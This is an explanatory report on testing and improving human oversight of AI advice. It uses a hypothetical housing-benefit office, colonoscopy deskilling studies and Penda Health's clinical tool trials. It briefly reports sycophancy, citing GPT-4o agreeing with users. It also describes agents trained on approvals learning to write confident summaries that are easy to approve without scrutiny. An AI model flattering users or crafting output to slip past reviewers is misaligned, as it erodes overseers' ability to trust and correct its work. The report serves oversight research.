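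The housing office would have a similar problem if its supplier trained the AI on caseworkers' ratings. If caseworkers gave a thumbs-up to every recommendation they accepted and a thumbs-down to every one they rejected, their ratings would contain the same mistakes as their decisions.

If the office uses a chatbot, it can also test for sycophancy. It sends the chatbot the same closed claim twice, once with a remark that the caseworker thinks the claimant is honest and once that she suspects a lie. The documents are identical, so the chatbot should assess them the same way both times. If its assessment changes on 8 claims out of 100 before an update and on 20 afterwards, the office should ask the supplier what changed.

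### When people pick up the AI's bias

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether their biased model would affect new users. Another 50 people first judged arrays of faces on their own and called about half of them "sad". They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the model's became steadily more biased, from 51 percent "sad" in the first block of 50 arrays to 61 percent in the last.

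People gave these answers before they saw the model's answer for that array, so they had learned the model's bias from earlier arrays, as users of the dengue-prone model seemed to do. Making people decide first therefore doesn't fully protect their judgement.

When Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with human participants, the final group showed no measurable increase in bias. Two further groups showed that bias depended on both the content of the answers and whether they were labelled as human or AI. "Sad" responses rose from 51 to 55 percent among people who saw the model's answers but thought they came from a person, and from 49 to 55 percent among people who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI.

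An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. The two algorithms had equally large measured effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A survey asking caseworkers whether the AI has changed their judgement could therefore miss a harmful influence.

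The faces experiment covers only one turn of the loop, because nobody retrained the model on the answers of the people it had influenced. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effect lasts. Caseworkers have more information than a half-second glimpse of some faces provides, which may make them harder to sway, but they also see the AI's advice 25 times a day for months.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides some evidence that warning users that an AI could be wrong reduces how much of its bias they take on. The finding comes from an experiment in which 175 students classified images of fictitious tissue samples with AI support.

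### When people lose practice

People may also get worse at a task because an AI does part of it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called *adenomas*, can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after, when it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent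 of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop in detection. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more often male, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients were having the examination. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

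A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
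| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse after using the AI than before.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once people work without the AI again. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have lost no skill because they had never relied on the AI, which didn't improve their results even when it was on. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' detection rate after AI extends down to about 23 percent, which would be a drop of five percentage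 points.

Other studies are more reassuring but have similar weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is a favourable editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations than those trained conventionally, but they compared only six people.

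Some replies to the Polish study question whether a loss of unaided skill is always bad. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can focus on other parts. They think this becomes unsafe when an organisation fails to keep the skills it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

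In the reply printed with that letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating. They also point out that skill loss could distort trials of the AI. If doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without AI, the AI will seem more useful than it is. The same could happen in the housing office. Caseworkers are right on 80 percent of claims alone and 90.3 percent with the AI, a benefit of 10.3 percentage points. If their unaided accuracy fell to 74 percent and their accuracy with the AI stayed the same, the apparent benefit would grow to 16.3 points. The office therefore needs to know how accurate its caseworkers were before they had the AI.

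### When outcomes don't correct people

People might notice an AI's mistakes if they could see how their decisions turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people recruited online who said they were physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the treatment worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

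In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the treatment and 20 percent without it. The physicians treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. When they later rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

In the second experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the treatment, so it was useless. The physicians still treated 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated the treatment's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when both ratings should have been zero.

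The physicians' choices made the evidence harder to interpret. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little evidence of how such patients would do without treatment. By treating fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, they also made the false labels look true. At the treatment rates above, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others. An evaluator who compared those figures would wrongly conclude that the AI could predict who would recover. Comparing only the treated patients would reveal the mistake, because 70 percent of them recovered under either label.

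The experiments don't show that AI labels are more misleading than other labels, because they lacked comparison groups that saw the same labels from a human source or saw no labels. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar pattern among members of the public without describing the labels as AI-based. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels could be reasonable for physicians who know nothing else about a disease. That defence is weaker for the effectiveness ratings, because the physicians gave them after seeing 60 outcomes.

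Telling caseworkers the outcome of each claim may therefore not be enough. They would learn more from a comparison, such as how often independent reviewers disagreed with refusals the AI recommended and how often they disagreed with refusals caseworkers made against its advice.

### When human standards move

Evaluators detect any of these changes by comparing people or the AI with a human standard, but that standard can also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea, which was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would be.

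Their ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect) and rose by 0.44 points on average. Between the rounds, Zhang and her co-authors had tuned the AI system to the first-round ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The AI's ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, a smaller rise than the repeated idea's. When Zhang and her co-authors subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the AI's apparent gain became a loss of 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance.

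Zhang and colleagues' evidence can't establish whether the AI improved, so their conclusion that the gains from tuning were only temporary is stronger than their evidence supports. The rise in the repeated idea's rating could be due to chance, and after the correction the confidence interval for the AI's change runs from −0.77 to +0.45. With only one repeated idea per person, the correction adds a lot of noise. Their advice to include repeated items in every round is still sound, and using several would make the correction more precise.

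The housing office can apply this to the experienced caseworkers who re-judge its claims. Suppose their judgements match the AI's advice on 70 percent of late claims in January and 76 percent in July, after an update. In both months they also judge the same 100 old claims, and the office compares their judgements with the AI's original advice on those claims. If that agreement rises from 70 to 75 percent, the update may have contributed only one point of the six-point rise on late claims. The other five could come from a change in the reviewers, who may use the AI in their own work and have started to judge claims as it does. Adding reviewers who have never used the AI would help to show whether that is the cause.

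### A routine for the housing office

The office should start by drawing a diagram of where each decision and rating goes next, including the supplier's training data and the accuracy figures in the managers' reports. The diagram should mark every point where independent evidence of the right answer comes in. Some paths may have none. For example, if the AI misreads a type of tenancy agreement and recommends refusal, the caseworker accepts, and the family doesn't appeal, the refusal enters the training data as a right answer, and the error could survive every update.

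Next, the office has caseworkers decide some claims without AI advice. If it withholds the advice on a random 5 percent, that makes 500 claims a month, or 25 per caseworker, which is about a day's work. At their usual accuracy, caseworkers would make about 50 more wrong decisions a month than with the advice. The office can avoid much of this harm by recording the unaided decision, then showing the advice and letting the caseworker reconsider before the letter goes out. But caseworkers may take less care if they know that advice is coming, so the office should also test them occasionally on closed claims with no AI.

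It can then track aided and unaided accuracy separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80 to 74 percent, it needs about 770 AI-free claims from each period, or more if some caseworkers make many more mistakes than others. Collecting 770 claims would take about six weeks, and re-judging them to establish the right answers would take about 230 hours, at 18 minutes each. If unaided accuracy falls, a few weeks without the AI would show whether it recovers, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest it might.

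The independently judged claims have to stay out of the supplier's training data. Otherwise the next version may learn their answers and score well on them without improving on other claims. Sending the supplier only the overall score and replacing some of the claims each quarter make it harder to tune the AI to the test. The 100 old claims used to detect drift should stay the same unless a change in the benefit rules alters their correct answers.

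Finally, the office checks whether caseworkers learn from outcomes. Every few months, it can survey them again on how many recommendations were wrong, this time for each type of claim, and compare their answers with the independent review. If the AI is wrong on 5 percent of ordinary tenancies and 30 percent of sublets but caseworkers guess 10 percent for both, the feedback isn't reaching them in a form they can use.

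## Using the findings to change design and training

The housing office can use evidence from test claims, interviews and records to work out why its caseworkers accept 52 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations, and then choose a remedy.

### From a pattern to a cause

A caseworker might accept a wrong recommendation for any of four reasons, each with its own evidence and its own remedy:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Change that fits |
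|---|---|---|
| Didn't look | She opened no documents, even on a quiet day | Interface: put the payslip next to the AI's figure for the wage |
| Couldn't see the error | She opened the right document and still accepted the advice, with plenty of time | Training in that kind of error, or an AI that states which figure it used |
| Felt unable to object | She describes the conflict in an interview, or rejects the same advice in a confidential test | Authority: stop managers from questioning only the overrides |
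| Had no time | She catches more errors when she has fewer claims | Workload: lower the targets |

One kind of evidence is rarely enough. The log may show that a caseworker didn't open the payslip, but she could have been rushed or believed that the AI had already checked it. The office can test this by halving the number of claims she handles for a few days. If she starts opening payslips, she probably lacked time; otherwise, a habit or a false belief is more likely.

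Suppose the office reviews the 52 wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted in its test. The caseworkers had opened no evidence in 30 cases, had opened it but missed its conflict with the recommendation in 16, and had noticed the conflict but accepted the recommendation in six. The office then repeats the test with similar claims and twice the time, and the number accepted without opening any evidence falls from 30 to 12. Lack of time therefore explains about 18 of the 52 errors.

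Based on these counts, protecting caseworkers who override the AI could prevent at most six of the 52 errors. Giving them more time could prevent at most about 18, and probably fewer, because some caseworkers would open the payslip and still miss the error.

### How Penda Health introduced AI Consult

The same causes can explain why people ignore good advice, which was the main problem at Penda Health. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of medical training and a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinician pressed a button, a language model read the visit notes and commented on the diagnosis or treatment.

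In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report that use of the tool grew from 4 to 47 percent of visits in eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. Any tool that works only on request has this weakness, because people don't ask for help with mistakes they don't know they are making. Clinicians' ratings did not reveal the problem, since 99.5 percent were positive.

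A panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62 percent of these visits. They acted on 22 percent of the advice that could have protected a patient, but their final notes reflected 58 percent of the harmful advice (67 of 115 cases).

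The two percentages may not be comparable, so clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good may not be real. The researchers rechecked the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who left such a note unchanged would appear to have adopted harmful advice, even though the tool had only failed to correct her.

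### Finding out why clinicians ignored the alerts

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which checks the notes each time a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

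Running the check earlier made it easier for clinicians to act on the advice, without changing the advice itself. Penda had considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

From the end of January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in *shadow mode*, recording the alerts it would have shown without displaying them. Penda then compared the two groups' "left in red" rates, meaning the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference.

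Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so it reasoned that clinicians might be missing them, not reading them or choosing to ignore them. Staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that advice often arrived late because the system was slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so coaches asked them to write during the visit. To persuade those who saw the alerts and ignored them, Penda appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to give advice and discussed real cases in training. It also showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers', and many were surprised by their ranking.

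The left-in-red rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the rest. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less common errors were in the group with the tool:

| Type of error | First month | After Penda began coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
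| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. But the first month's figures for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance, and Penda changed the software and the coaching around the same time, so it's unclear which helped. The raters judged visits from written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

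An organisation that copies Penda should be careful with the left-in-red rate, because it rewards agreement with the AI. One clinician complained about getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Standing by that prescription would count against the clinician under this measure. It would be fairer to review a sample of unresolved alerts and count only those that the clinician was wrong to ignore.

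### Whether patients benefited

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later trial, designed to measure patient benefit, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

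Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of patients whose clinician did not. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore didn't show that patients benefited. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but it could have missed a modest improvement.

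Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients need little treatment, so even much better reasoning may barely change how they fare. The tool may still matter a great deal to a few of them. Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed by Michigan Public (2026), says it helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

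Clinicians were still ignoring good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases. At least 89 of those justified responses departed from the advice in some way, since only 195 responses followed it fully, so a target of complete compliance would have penalised clinicians for justified decisions.

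### Deciding whether to keep the written reason

The housing office has the opposite problem, and its managers still want to make caseworkers write a reason before accepting a recommendation. Suppose their study finds that this cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 52 to 40 percent and raises rejection of right advice from 5 to 8 percent. For 10,000 live claims:

| | Without the written reason | With it |
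|---|---|---|
| AI errors accepted | 520 | 400 |
| Right advice rejected | 450 | 720 |
| Right decisions | 9,030 (90.3%) | 8,880 (88.8%) |

The safeguard prevents 120 mistakes but causes 270, so the office would make fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation. It just reaches the office's target of catching 60 percent of errors, but it exceeds the 4 percent limit on rejecting right advice. The managers could still defend it, but only if accepting an AI error did more than 2.25 times (270 ÷ 120) as much harm as rejecting right advice.

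It is hard to see why a prevented mistake would matter more than a new one, because both end with someone wrongly refused benefit or wrongly awarded it. Any difference depends on how many of each kind are prevented and introduced. Suppose 80 percent of the prevented mistakes are wrong refusals and 80 percent of the new ones are wrong awards, which is about the best mix the managers could hope for. A wrong refusal would still have to be more than 4.6 times as bad as a wrong award for the safeguard to do more good than harm. That leaves out the time spent writing about 8,700 reasons a month, which would be 290 hours at two minutes each.

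The safeguard falls short even at the favourable end of the study's margin of error. The true rise in wrongly rejected advice could be as small as one percentage point, or 90 claims a month. If the safeguard still caught 120 more errors, the office would gain 30 right decisions, well below its minimum of 100.

In signal detection terms, the problem seems to be that caseworkers became more suspicious of the advice without getting much better at seeing which recommendations were wrong. Their sensitivity rose only from about 1.6 to 1.7, while their threshold for rejecting advice fell from 0.85 to 0.58. This fits the causes the office found. Writing a reason doesn't help someone who has read the payslip and misunderstood it, and a caseworker with no time can avoid the writing by rejecting the advice.

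Requiring a written reason might still work for some claims. Under the rule, caseworkers catch 12 percentage points more of the AI's wrong advice but also reject 3 points more of its right advice, so accuracy improves wherever the AI is wrong more than 20 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong on 30 percent of sublets, caseworkers required to give a reason on 1,000 of them would catch 36 more errors and make 21 more wrong rejections. The managers could drop the general rule and test a narrower one on sublets, this time requiring a reason for rejections too. They would have to measure the effect again, since caseworkers may respond differently when the rule covers only one type of claim.

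### Changing how the AI gives advice

Organisations can also have the AI ask for the user's view before giving its own, argue both sides, or withhold advice that is likely to be wrong.

Some evidence supports asking people for their own view before advising them, but little of it isolates the effect of asking first. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split possible lottery winnings of £97 between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT after stating an initial preference. The AI's advice didn't change how people split the money, but the experiment can't show whether stating a preference first protected them from its influence, because everyone who received advice had done so. Deciding first gave physicians no clear protection in the heart-sound experiment.

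A chatbot that asks for the user's view may also simply agree with it, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o tended to do. This is another reason to hide the caseworker's first judgement from the chatbot.

Researchers have partly tested having an AI argue both sides. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, reasons against the AI's answer reduced overreliance when people trusted the AI highly, but showing them all the time made some people's decisions worse. The Anthropic trial with data analysts found that one-sided advice was influential, but had no group whose agent argued both sides. For questions with no single right answer, presenting both cases seems a sensible default. On routine claims, where nine recommendations in ten are right, a persuasive case for the wrong answer could do more harm than good.

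Withholding advice makes sense where people do better alone. If caseworkers are right on 80 percent of claims when working alone, and respond to right and wrong advice as they do now, the AI's advice helps them as long as it is wrong on less than about 32 percent of claims. Above that, the office should switch it off. But an AI that sometimes stays silent may also change how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a test of this, in which researchers varied whether the AI withheld advice during six decisions, then measured how readily people accepted its advice on two more.

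### Proposals for people who oversee agents

AI agents that carry out long tasks are harder to check because there is much more to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the shortcuts that software developers use to cope. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

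Mitchell and her co-authors argue that overseeing an agent erodes the skills needed to do it well. A person who mostly approves the agent's work gets less practice at the task, loses track of what the agent is doing and eventually approves without much thought. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

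They propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could make an agent stop before risky actions, group related changes so that a person can review them together, and use software to check anything that doesn't need judgement. At important moments, the agent might ask the person, "What evidence would change your mind?" Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also make sure that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. For example, a housing-benefit caseworker with a target for closing claims has an incentive to approve the work.

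The paper argues from earlier research and doesn't test these proposals. Some have weaker support than it suggests. It says recording a view before seeing the agent's recommendation prevents *anchoring*, the pull of the first answer someone sees, but experiments on deciding first have had mixed results. The question about evidence resembles the written reason and could fail in the same way. Evidence on skill loss is also divided, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show.

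The strongest proposals, such as breaks, rotation and separate reviewers, don't depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and using missed ones to trigger a break or retraining. This would be useful for a whole team but unreliable for one person. A caseworker who catches 48 percent of errors and sees ten planted ones a month has a 55 percent chance of missing three in a row that month, even if her attention never changes.

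Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data and that people may dislike systems that slow them down. They also reject the argument that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because reading these takes the same attention that long use of agents wears down, and because no interface can fix an impossible workload. Their reasoning is persuasive, but it doesn't show which of their own remedies have benefits that outweigh the drawbacks.

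### Testing again on fresh cases

The office has to test each change on claims that weren't used to design it. Caseworkers may remember the old planted errors, and a screen built to expose misread payslips will do well on them. Also, if the office tries a remedy on the type of claim with the worst results, the next results will probably look better even if the remedy does nothing, because some of the bad results were due to chance.

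A comparison group guards against this. The office has only 20 caseworkers, so it could introduce the change to five of them each month, in random order, and compare them with those still waiting. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* trial, one of the designs that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) considers for people who use an algorithm many times.

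The office should test after a few weeks, again after several months, and whenever the supplier updates the AI. If Penda had stopped its study after the first month, it would have found no clear reduction in treatment errors. Benefits can also fade, and the Penda clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved had got worse again by the end of the study.

### What to report

A useful report gives the results for right and wrong advice separately and compares the person working with the AI to each working alone. It also states which version of the AI people used, where the planted errors came from, and who decided the right answers. Who decides can change the result. Penda's own team found no unsafe advice in an audit of 100 visits, while the physicians who later reviewed 1,469 visits found harmful advice in 8 percent. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two groups probably judged by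 different standards.

Medical researchers have a standard checklist for reporting trials of AI, called CONSORT-AI, which *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed. The housing office needs something shorter that its managers will read. For its first test, it might write:

> Twenty caseworkers decided 400 closed claims with the AI's advice. They rejected 48 of 100 wrong recommendations and 15 of 300 right ones. At the live error rate, about 90.3 percent of their decisions would be right, with a margin of error of more than two points. Accepting every recommendation would give 90.0 percent, so we cannot tell whether checking helps.

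The office should also publish the result on the written reason, even though it is disappointing. Otherwise another office may spend 290 hours a month finding out the same thing.

### When the human check adds nothing

If the office's remedies fail and repeated tests show that caseworkers add nothing to the AI's accuracy, the office can redesign their job, openly automate the decisions or withdraw the system.

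Redesign is the natural first choice when caseworkers could contribute something the AI can't. Reviewing 10,000 claims a month at 18 minutes each takes 3,000 hours. If that work produces only 30 more right decisions than accepting every recommendation, each additional right decision takes 100 hours. The office might get more from the same people if they phoned claimants whose circumstances may have changed, or concentrated on the types of claim the AI often gets wrong.

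Automating openly means telling claimants that software makes the decision, meeting the legal requirements for automated decisions and giving people a quick way to reach someone who can change the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an AI agent takes. It recommends relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, and matching oversight to how risky and reversible an action is. By that standard, the housing office might automate awards for ordinary tenancies but keep people in charge of refusals, because a family that is refused can lose its home. The office would have to test the AI's reliability against independently judged claims, not against caseworkers' final decisions.

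Withdrawing the AI would lead to 1,030 more wrong decisions a month, because caseworkers decide 9,030 claims correctly with its advice and 8,000 without it. Withdrawal could still be the right choice if the AI's errors fell mainly on one group, such as disabled claimants, and neither the supplier nor the caseworkers could stop them. The office would also have to withdraw the AI if the law required a person to exercise real judgement and every redesign left caseworkers approving whatever the AI recommended.
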